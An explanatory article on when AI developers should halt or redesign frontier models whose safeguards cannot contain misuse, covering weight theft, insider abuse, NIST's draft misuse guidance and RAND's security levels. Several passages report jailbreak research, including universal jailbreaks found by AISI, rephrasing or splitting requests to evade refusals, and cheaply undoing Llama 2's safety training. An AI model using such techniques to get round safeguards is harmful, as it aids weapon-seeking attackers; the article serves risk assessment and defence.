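# When to stop or redesign an AI model because safeguards cannot contain misuse, including theft and insider abuse

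## What does it mean to stop or redesign a model because of misuse?

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, explain laboratory methods and find security holes. Misuse is the deliberate use of such a model to cause serious harm. Developers normally respond with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or watching for suspicious accounts. If safeguards cannot make misuse unlikely enough, the developer can redesign the model or stop some or all work on it.

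Companies have already come close to having to choose whether to stop or redesign a model. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. A company's other options in that position, and how late it can use them, depend on how far along the model is.

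### From planning to release

Protecting a model means protecting a file of numbers called weights. A model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between units. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model or train it further however they like. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which a thief who copies the file does not have to pay.

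During planning, there are no weights to steal. The developer chooses the training data, the size of the model and how customers will access it. It can already gather some evidence of danger by testing earlier models to see how dangerous abilities grow with scale. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a catalogue of practices for the most advanced developers, includes such tests.

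Weights exist from the start of training, usually in several copies, because developers regularly save the state of a run in files called checkpoints. The long first phase, pretraining, gives the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning then shapes its behaviour, normally including teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. A checkpoint saved before the model learns to refuse already has the knowledge, so theft during training can be worse than theft afterwards. The people who can access the weights during training are the researchers and engineers on the run, the administrators of the computers and, if the developer rents its computers, possibly some staff of the firm that owns them.

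Testing can give outsiders access to the model. The UK government wanted external evaluators to have versions without safety measures, since a thief could obtain such a version. It also wanted them to use an interface that does not let them download the model, unless the developer could be sure that no copies would spread. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often begins around the same time and with fewer safeguards than customers will face. Many employees may then send requests to the model, while far fewer can copy the model file.

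Developers can release a model in two ways. Most leading developers offer access through an app or an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive answers, while the weights stay on machines that the developer or a hosting partner controls. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterward.

### Three routes to misuse

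A person who wants to misuse a model can use the product as a customer, steal the weights, recruit an insider, or be one. An insider is an employee, contractor or executive with legitimate access to the model or the systems around it.

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted these dangers into two classes. "Deployment risks" come from active use of a model, including use by malicious or compromised staff. "Containment risks" come from merely possessing it, because somebody might steal it. Insiders can create both kinds of risk, since an employee can put dangerous requests to the internal version of the model or steal the weights. Safeguards divide in much the same way. Deployment safeguards limit what people can do with a running model, and security safeguards stop people from copying, altering or accessing it without permission.

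Biological weapons are the usual example. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a hypothetical malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. In this scenario, a model's advice would give the person a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Few people today have both the skill and the desire to do this, and such a model would supply the skill to anyone who wanted to try.

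The developer has several tools to prevent misuse by customers. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations, and check who its customers are. It can also add a filter, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Users still find "jailbreaks", patterns of wording that get around the refusals. Such attacks have become harder, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps still sometimes works. However, the developer sees the traffic, so it can close an account or fix a weakness.

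Almost all of these safeguards fail against someone who steals the model's weights. Filters, monitoring and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the weights, but further training can remove it. The Carnegie Endowment points to experiments in which researchers cheaply undid the safety training of Llama 2, a Meta model with public weights. So even a model that no customer could jailbreak would be dangerous if stolen. Preventing theft takes encryption, isolated networks, tight limits on who can access the weights, and alarms for intruders. RAND, a research institute, grades such protection on a scale of security levels. These measures have to work before the weights are copied, because afterwards the developer can't monitor how the copy is used or cut off access to it.

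Insiders are hard for both kinds of safeguard to stop. Security against outsiders lets employees through by design, and the internal version of a model may lack the filters applied to customers. Some measures do apply to insiders. The UK government listed staff screening and continued monitoring of personnel. Anthropic promised to give access to weights only to staff whose jobs require it, and to put controls on internal use of more dangerous models. The deployment standards in Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) cover employees as well as customers.

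What a developer would have to stop depends on how people could gain access to the model to misuse it. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early proposal from a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses bioweapons as an example. Under this proposal, a developer that cannot keep users from getting the model's help with a weapon should not deploy it, even internally. If the developer cannot protect the weights from theft, it should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

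### What "stopping" covers

People use "stop" and "pause" for at least six decisions, and these differ a good deal in what they protect against.

| Decision | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not starting a training run | The new weights never exist | Misuse of the developer's earlier models | Yes, at the price of delay |
| Pausing a run | Further growth in the model's abilities | Theft of the checkpoints saved so far | Yes, the run can resume from a checkpoint |
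| Restricting internal deployment | Misuse by employees who lose access | Theft, and misuse by those who keep access | Yes |
| Withholding release | Misuse by customers | Theft and insider abuse | Yes |
| Cancelling the project | Further training and any release | Theft of whatever weights the company keeps | Largely, while data, code, weights and staff remain |
| Deleting the weights | Later theft or abuse of those copies | Use of any copy that somebody has already taken | No, the developer would have to train the model again |

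Withholding release is the decision that outsiders notice, but it does not protect a model from theft. Pausing training doesn't either if the checkpoints are stored on a poorly protected network. The UK government said in 2023 that merely possessing some models may be dangerous when the developer cannot secure them.

A developer can also withdraw a model after release if it has kept the weights private. Anthropic's 2025 policy matched each kind of stop to a kind of failure. The company would first try interim measures, such as blocking certain responses or moving the weights to an isolated network. If deployment safeguards still fell short, it would replace the model with a weaker one, and it could bring the original back once the safeguards were ready. If security still fell short, it would delete the weights. It would also pause pretraining of any equally capable model until security was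 up to standard, but weak deployment safeguards alone would not stop training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that policy in February 2026.

Sources disagree somewhat about the last step, deleting the model. The Carnegie Endowment says a developer without adequate safeguards should not "even store" a model with the bioweapon ability. METR asked only for the best security available and a halt to further models. Deletion is the only measure in the table that ends the risk of future theft, but also the only one that destroys what the company paid for. Anthropic expected to need it rarely because it thought interim protections would be available. Whether that is right depends on how well those protections work against the likely thief, since a weakly protected model can be stolen for as long as the company stores it.

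Developers can reverse most kinds of stopping but cannot undo a theft or an open-weight release, which is a good reason to stop early when in doubt. The UK government drew the related conclusion that developers should deploy models in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones. Even a temporary stop has a drawback, though. METR observed that the ability to help with bioweapons will probably arrive together with abilities that are very useful in medical research, and researchers cannot use those abilities while the model is out of use.

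### What redesign covers

Redesigning a model means changing the model, its training or how people access it to lower the risk of misuse without ending the project. A developer might leave certain biology texts out of the training data, offer a planned open-weight model only through an API, or have a weaker model answer questions in one dangerous field. Leaving out the texts changes the model's weights, so it offers some protection even after a theft. The other two changes only restrict access, so someone who steals the weights can bypass them, as they can bypass filters.

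Redesigning a model is cheapest before training, so a company that considers misuse only when the finished model fails a test has missed that chance. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2024 that a developer has to remove dangerous material before a training run, that finding all of it is hard, and that a second run to remove a little more would be very expensive. Removing this material might also make the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology.

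### The conditional commitment

Much of the current thinking about when to stop goes back to an idea from the autumn of 2023, in which a developer promises in advance to stop if a model has a certain capability and the developer lacks the safeguards that capability requires. In the bioweapon example, the capability is guiding a novice to a weapon, and the developer needs one safeguard strong enough against determined users and another strong enough against thieves.

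Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023 and credited the design to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR), which published its own explanation a week later. Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever it became able to build models whose safety requirements it could not yet meet. In October, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) asked the major companies to make detailed "if-then" commitments of this kind, open to independent scrutiny, until regulation was complete.

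The same month, the UK government published its catalogue ahead of the AI Safety Summit that it hosted on 1 and 2 November. The catalogue gave the idea its fullest early statement, under the name "responsible capability scaling". Under this approach, a developer sets risk thresholds in advance and ties them to observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether the model had crossed one. It adds lower "buffer" thresholds so that a fast-improving model does not overshoot the real ones. It commits to particular safeguards at each threshold, then assesses the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, because they may not be enough. It also prepares to pause training or cut access if the model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, which includes warning customers that they might lose access. The government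 described the catalogue as a snapshot of emerging practice and said that it was not mandating any combination of policies.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below their thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats these commitments as the start of formal risk thresholds in AI. In 2025 alone, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, their written policies on severe risks.

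Part of the appeal of a conditional pause is that people can agree on the condition while disagreeing about the forecast. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can both sign, since the second person expects the promise to require little beyond testing. METR made this argument, but some readers worried that conditional pauses would be seen as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could agree on one. Within a month, METR revised its text to say that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. The Carnegie Endowment also said that voluntary promises will not, in the long run, keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

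The formula also makes the decision look more mechanical than it is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an industry body's survey of its members' policies, describes two thresholds applied in sequence. The first is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards. The second is whether the risk is acceptable with those safeguards in place, and training or deployment may continue only if it is. Companies can describe a dangerous ability fairly concretely, but their policies tend to define acceptable risk with vague words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriately".

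## When are safeguards not good enough?

The most detailed public procedure for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. NIST released *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) as a first draft for public comment and published a revision, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025. The voluntary guideline covers "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger public safety if misused. NIST wants a developer to forecast what a planned model will be able to do, describe who might misuse it, measure its abilities once it exists, and attack its safeguards. The developer then estimates the remaining risk and compares it with its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept.

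### Forecasts and threat profiles

The developer makes the forecast before training, when stopping costs least. It looks for similar models whose dangerous abilities have already been measured, estimates how far the new model will exceed them, and records how uncertain that estimate is. If a serious risk remains possible, it plans to test the model more often during training. More data and computing power usually improve a model, but NIST warns that they are only a rough guide to any particular dangerous ability.

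Next, the developer writes threat profiles. In the 2025 draft, each profile names a malicious actor, lists the chain of tasks the actor would have to complete, and marks those the model could help with. One ability may need several profiles because, for instance, a criminal gang and a state would make different use of a model that finds software flaws.

Listing the whole chain keeps the developer from treating knowledge as the only obstacle. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and a way to spread it. NIST notes that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk much more than the model does. For each profile, the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. These estimates depend on how many such people exist, how motivated they are, and what they could already do with other tools.

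### Measuring what the model can do

In the 2024 draft, NIST suggested automated tests on tasks that are easier than the dangerous one. These take little effort, so they can come first. A model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes needs slower and more realistic tests.

One such test is an uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who do not. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, describes a study in which people without specialist training wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher for those using leading models than for those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI checked some model-written instructions in a laboratory, but a feasible plan is only one of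 the steps needed to cause harm.

Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, including its instructions and tools, without changing the model itself. The model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. An attacker can spend much longer than two weeks on this, so NIST tells developers to allow for the difference in effort when they interpret a low score.

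### Testing the safeguards

Under a standard NIST set in 2024, a developer should verify that a well-resourced red team, a group that plays the attacker, cannot misuse the model under realistic conditions before concluding that a real attacker is unlikely to succeed. The team should consist of outsiders with no stake in a good result, and it should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. Because real attackers may have more time, the developer can compensate by giving the team extra access or an easier task. The developer should also state how long it expects the result to hold, since ways around safeguards become public.

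No system that AISI had tested by the end of 2025 would have met that standard if it were taken literally. For every system, AISI's experts found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across many kinds of malicious request. The answers they obtained with these attacks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. By then, NIST had softened its wording. In its 2025 draft, it asks developers to evaluate whether a red team can misuse the model, but doesn't say that the team must fail.

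AISI's attackers always succeeded, but the effort they needed varied widely. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart by timing how long an expert took to find an attack that reliably produced answers to requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes, because the expert could use a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. It also cautions that these tests measure how often a model complies, not whether its answers are correct or whether a novice could use them.

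AISI credits the improvement to added layers of protection, including real-time filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to faster fixes for weaknesses that testers find. Developers have applied these protections unevenly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by an AISI researcher, put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

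More capable models do not automatically resist attacks better. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science exam with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Differences in scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. A developer planning a more dangerous model therefore has no reason to expect its safeguards to match the added danger without more work on them.

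According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI needed six hours in 2026 to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks the model carries out over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

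In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend. FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions, looking for a reliable way to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed at a much lower cost.

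There is less favourable evidence about GPT-5.6, but it is second-hand. The security vendor Penligent, in its account of OpenAI's safety document for the model, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing up to launch. Attackers developed some of them within hours, with extensive "grey-box" access (partial inside knowledge of the system).

Both results can be true, because FAR.AI's finding only covers attacks up to a certain cost and AISI's testers had help that an ordinary customer lacks. Which result matters more depends on the attacker. The Carnegie Endowment's hypothetical weapon-maker has $50,000 and could afford a $14,000 attack, but would have no inside knowledge and would risk losing the account with every attempt. Safeguards of this quality make misuse rarer and slower but do not rule it out, so the developer still has to estimate the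 remaining risk.

### Putting a number on the remaining risk

NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how large it would be. An example is easier to follow with the size of the harm fixed, so let a catastrophe be an event that kills more than 1,000 people. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the UK's National Risk Register uses that number as one of its marks of a catastrophic event. The developer can then add up the three routes to misuse:

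yearly risk = sum over routes of (chance of hostile access × chance that access leads to catastrophe)

Every number in this example is invented, and NIST does not prescribe this formula.

| Route | Chance of hostile access in a year | Chance that access leads to catastrophe | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers using the product | 1 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| Theft of the weights | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
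| Insiders | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.00003 |
| Total | | | 0.00027 |

Hostile access to the product is certain, because someone with bad intentions will always open an account. The very low chance of catastrophe in that row already includes the effect of the deployment safeguards. A theft is much less likely, but it is 100 times as likely to end in catastrophe, because the deployment safeguards barely hinder a thief.

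Suppose the developer's risk tolerance is 0.0001, or one catastrophe in 10,000 years. The total of 0.00027 is nearly three times that. Perfecting the product's safeguards or withholding release would each remove only the first row, leaving 0.00023.

The developer has to make theft less likely. The other two routes together use up 0.00007 of the tolerance, so theft can contribute at most 0.00003. Dividing that by 0.004 gives a maximum chance of theft of 0.0075 a year, down from 0.05, or one theft every 133 years instead of every 20. If the developer never released the model, theft could contribute up to 0.00007, which allows a chance of 0.0175 a year. The present chance of 0.05 is still above that, so the developer exceeds its own limit just by keeping the weights.

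### What happens when the numbers are uncertain

No developer knows these inputs so precisely. Suppose the chance of theft could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2, and the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.02. The total for all three routes is 0.000074 with the lowest values, which is within the tolerance, and 0.00407 with the highest, which is about 40 times the tolerance. Two reasonable people could therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence.

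Going with whichever verdict seems more likely can be a mistake. Suppose the developer is 90 percent confident in the lowest values and gives the highest values a 10 percent chance. The average risk is then about 0.00047, nearly five times the tolerance, even though the developer thinks the model is probably fine. Most of that average comes from the highest values. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar point in its comments on NIST's first draft, saying that developers should not assume uncertainty makes things safer and that uncertainty often calls for more caution. However, the 10 percent in this example is also a guess, and a developer could get almost any answer by changing it.

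NIST's 2024 draft recommends that developers leave a margin of safety between a model's estimated risk and their risk tolerance. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain. It also allows for attackers who learn new techniques after release.

Even a modest margin can change what the developer has to do. If the developer in the example aims for half its tolerance, or 0.00005, then the risk from customers and insiders alone exceeds the target. Preventing theft completely would no longer be enough, so the developer would also have to improve the product's safeguards, tighten its controls on staff, or both.

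The calculation is probably more useful for finding the biggest source of risk than for certifying that a model is safe. With the original estimates, theft accounts for about three quarters of the total, and it remains the largest source even if the developer has overestimated it fourfold. The developer therefore has good reason to work on security before adding another filter, even if it doesn't trust the total.

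### NIST's rule for halting development

The July 2024 draft required a version of this calculation before training. Under Practice 3.2, a developer combines its estimate of the model's dangerous abilities with the probability that someone steals the model, and compares the result with its risk tolerance. If the risk is too high, the developer should "adjust or halt further development" until the risk of theft is within its limits. It should repeat the estimate before any later decision that could make the model much more dangerous. In the worked example, theft alone contributes 0.0002, twice the tolerance, so the developer would not start training until its security improved.

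The January 2025 draft lists the halt as one of five recommendations under a renumbered Practice 3.2, on maintaining good security. The halt was previously part of a separate practice. The table compares the two versions.

| | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to a halt | Estimated risk from theft is above the developer's limit | The developer learns that the risk of unauthorised access has increased |
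| When development can continue | The risk of theft is adequately managed and within the developer's thresholds | The risk of unauthorised access is "adequately managed" |
| Setting a risk limit | A practice of its own, with a threshold for each threat profile | One consideration when choosing safeguards |
| If the risk of a release is too high | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |

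NIST kept the first draft's principle that a developer should build a model whose safety depends on secrecy only after sufficiently reducing the risk of unauthorised access. The developer should also still estimate that risk. But the instruction to halt now applies when the developer learns that the risk has increased. A company whose security has always been poor may never learn of an increase, and would have to rely on the broader principle and its own interpretation of "sufficiently".

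The 2025 draft also made the margin of safety less clear by describing it as the gap between the risk a developer measures before release and the actual risk afterwards. A developer can choose how far below its limit to stay, but it cannot tell whether it has left this gap, because it cannot observe the actual risk of a rare catastrophe.

Many comments on the first draft questioned whether anyone could estimate these risks well enough. In a response that shares the draft's title, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI said that risk estimates were too unreliable for deciding whether to deploy a model. They preferred capability thresholds, because developers can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. They would use risk estimates mainly to set those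 thresholds. For the most capable models, they also wanted developers to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a particular use.

They also found a flaw in the halt rule. NIST applied the term "risk threshold" to the risk of theft, but theft is only one factor in the risk of harm. To estimate the risk of catastrophe in the example, the developer would have to multiply the 0.05 chance of theft by the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe. A company could therefore tolerate a much higher chance of theft for a harmless model than for a very dangerous one.

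MIRI shared the doubts about measurement but wanted firmer rules. It asked NIST to have developers describe "red lines", firm commitments to halt development or limit deployment if a model crosses a specific capability threshold. It also argued that developers should not set their own limits alone. As an example, it suggested that a developer should not deploy a model if deployment has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing more than 1,000 people. If this is a yearly limit, the model in the worked example meets it, even though that model fails its own developer's stricter tolerance. MIRI acknowledged that there was no good way to tell whether a model had crossed such a line, so for the most severe risks it wanted an independently assessed safety case.

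SIIA, a trade association for software companies, drew a more lenient conclusion from the same problem. It wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" when there is no technical guidance for carrying them out.

NIST's second draft is closer to Schuett and colleagues' position than to MIRI's. Under the draft, developers match safeguards to anticipated abilities, and the planning practices contain no red lines. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's announcement of the draft, credits feedback from more than 70 experts, but NIST did not say which comments led to which changes. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, welcomed the draft's fuller guidance on weighing benefits against risks when deciding whether to deploy or continue developing a model. It also asked NIST to encourage developers to involve independent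 experts in threat profiles, tests and red teams, since employees have a strong interest in the outcome.

Comments on the draft guideline closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still calls the guideline a draft.

### Absolute and marginal risk

In the 2025 draft, NIST also limited the guideline to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other models and tools already make possible. In the first draft, NIST had asked developers to consider such alternatives when estimating a model's impact, but had not limited the whole document to marginal risk. Absolute risk, by contrast, includes every catastrophe in which someone uses the model, even if that person could have used something else.

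Whether a developer measures absolute or marginal risk can reverse its decision, even if its model and safeguards stay the same. Suppose another company has already published the weights of an equally capable model, and nine out of ten catastrophes in the worked example would have happened anyway with that model. The absolute risk is still 0.00027, which is too high, but the marginal risk is 0.000027, well within the tolerance.

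The case for marginal risk is that a developer should not give up a useful model when doing so would prevent almost no harm. The Frontier Model Forum adds that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI, so a fixed standard will gradually become outdated. Such a standard is also hard for one company to maintain if its competitors accept weaker safeguards.

The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose ten developers each release a model that adds 0.00009 to the yearly risk. Each model stays below a tolerance of 0.0001, but together they add 0.0009, nine times the tolerance for a single model. Judging by marginal risk also lets the least careful developer weaken the standard for everyone, because once it has released a dangerous model without safeguards, the next dangerous model adds less risk.

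A fixed baseline avoids this problem. The developer picks a date, such as 2023, and compares every later model with what people could do then, so small increases add up. In June 2025, the Forum found that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared their models with existing tools, while Anthropic, under a policy it has since replaced, used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before counting safeguards.

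Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what attackers could already do with the alternatives, is the better measure of how much harm a developer would prevent by stopping, but a poor measure of whether the total danger from all AI models is acceptable, which no single developer controls. For the most capable model in the world, marginal risk may be nearly as high as the model's total risk, because an attacker has no equally good substitute. The gap is wider for developers that are further behind, who also have the most to gain from claiming that their models add nothing new. Such a claim needs evidence that the alternative is as helpful to an attacker and as easy to obtain.

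The comparison also changes with time. AISI points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so it becomes harder to ensure that every model with that ability has safeguards. Strong protection on the leading models can still create what AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can prepare before the ability becomes cheap and widely available. A developer that judges by marginal risk has less reason to withhold its model as others catch up, while one that uses a fixed baseline has just as much reason until safeguards, security or society's defences improve.

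## How does the risk of stolen weights change the decision?

The risk of theft means a developer has to decide earlier whether a model is safe enough. If customers were its only concern, it could wait until just before release. But somebody can steal the weights as soon as they exist, so the developer needs to be able to protect a dangerous model before training ends. Because the strongest protection takes years to build, the developer may have to decide well before the training run, when it sets its security budget and designs its data centres.

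A thief avoids the cost of training, and running the stolen model is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimates a cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, so a million words of answers would cost the thief less than $7. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts connect, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

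The developer cannot recall a stolen copy and may not know it exists. RAND notes that most intrusions by the more advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. A plan to stop work once a theft is discovered would therefore probably take effect too late.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These methods range from cracking passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND found evidence that people had already used most of the methods against real organisations.

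The experts then estimated which attackers could use each method. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" according to their people, time, money and existing access. Each security level (SL) is the protection that would probably stop the attacker class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some of what the developer must do |
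|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Require multifactor login, restrict access, keep logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Keep weights only on servers, monitor copies, hire outsiders to review security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Store weights centrally, let staff use them only through software that makes copying hard, add two independent layers of security |
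| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers | Isolate the storage, limit in hardware how fast data can leave, add four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state powers | Disconnect stored weights from all outside networks, supervise everyone with access, add eight independent layers |

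The dollar figures, including the $1 billion at SL5, are the attacker's budget for one operation, not the price of the defence.

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. At SL3 the developer has to assume that the attacker is already inside the company or knows about an unreported software flaw, so it needs independent layers of protection to keep one failure from exposing the weights. At SL4 the developer can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware for its most important protections, because a state may have a stock of unreported flaws.

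The hardware limit on outgoing data at SL4 relies on the difference in size between a leading model's weights, which take up terabytes, and its text answers, which take up very little. If a one-terabyte model sat behind a connection that could send only 100 kilobytes a second, copying it would take about 116 days, but the connection could still carry roughly 17,000 words of answers every second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

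Extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. A company can spend heavily on stopping hackers and still have its model stolen because an administrator took a bribe or someone left a second copy on a less secure machine.

The scale is less reliable at its higher levels. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and argued mainly about details at SL3. Above that, some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND describes its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not a standard. A company that claims to follow SL4 may therefore mean that it has adopted the measures RAND lists for that level, or only that it aims to stop the same attackers.

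### How long SL4 and SL5 take, and what they cost

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the necessary changes could take years. Two publications from 2026 are more specific about what a developer could build and when.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from AI companies, published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is meant to enable leading developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It focuses on buildings, hardware and organisational capabilities, because developers cannot add these at short notice.

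Under the draft, training, research and internal use all take place on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the machines that handle the weights directly are kept in "weight enclaves". Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and a physical limit on its outgoing connection prevents anyone from sending the weights out. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. These rules may make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, because such sites normally exchange large amounts of data during training.

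It is also hard to serve customers from a network without outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less for models that could automate AI research, because they think such models will earn their developers more through internal research than through sales.

Some of the hardware is not ready. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their memory protection, and chipmakers' commercial security models do not cover physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to request them while the chips are still being designed. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government involvement.

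RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argued that SL5 facilities that only run finished models "can be implemented today using proven technologies". These facilities have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not protect a model during training. If a developer trained a model under weaker protection, a thief could still steal it before it was moved into such a facility.

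Protecting weights is burdensome largely because it slows work. At SL4, RAND wants the developer to put preventing leaks ahead of other goals and to vet its investors. Some experts said that no more than a few dozen people should have authorised access to the weights, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Better software can ease the conflict between security and speed by letting researchers run experiments with the weights without being able to copy them.

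The financial cost of security depends partly on timing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. American data centre operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so they are already determining how well they will be able to protect future models.

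Even perfect protection of a model's weights would not protect the methods used to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learns the newest methods still has to train a model, but needs less computing power to do it. These methods are also harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. Security experts consulted for the paper thought even amateurs could feasibly steal them in several ways, such as through exposed passwords or careless former employees. Deleting a dangerous model stops thieves from taking its weights, but the developer's staff still know how to build another.

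### Which capabilities need which level

Anthropic and Google both use RAND's levels in their safety frameworks. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with Google's April 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework*. The capabilities are only roughly equivalent because the companies define them differently.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry | Google's recommendation for the industry |
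|---|---|---|
| Help people with limited skills or resources to make chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | SL2+ |
| Replace the rare experts needed to create new chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4 | No separate threshold |
| Give major help with severe cyberattacks | No threshold | SL2+ |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a dangerous scale | No threshold | SL2+ (exploratory) |
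| Speed up AI progress substantially | Roughly SL4 if the pace doubles | SL3 |
| Do all the work of a company's AI researchers | Roughly SL4 | SL4 |

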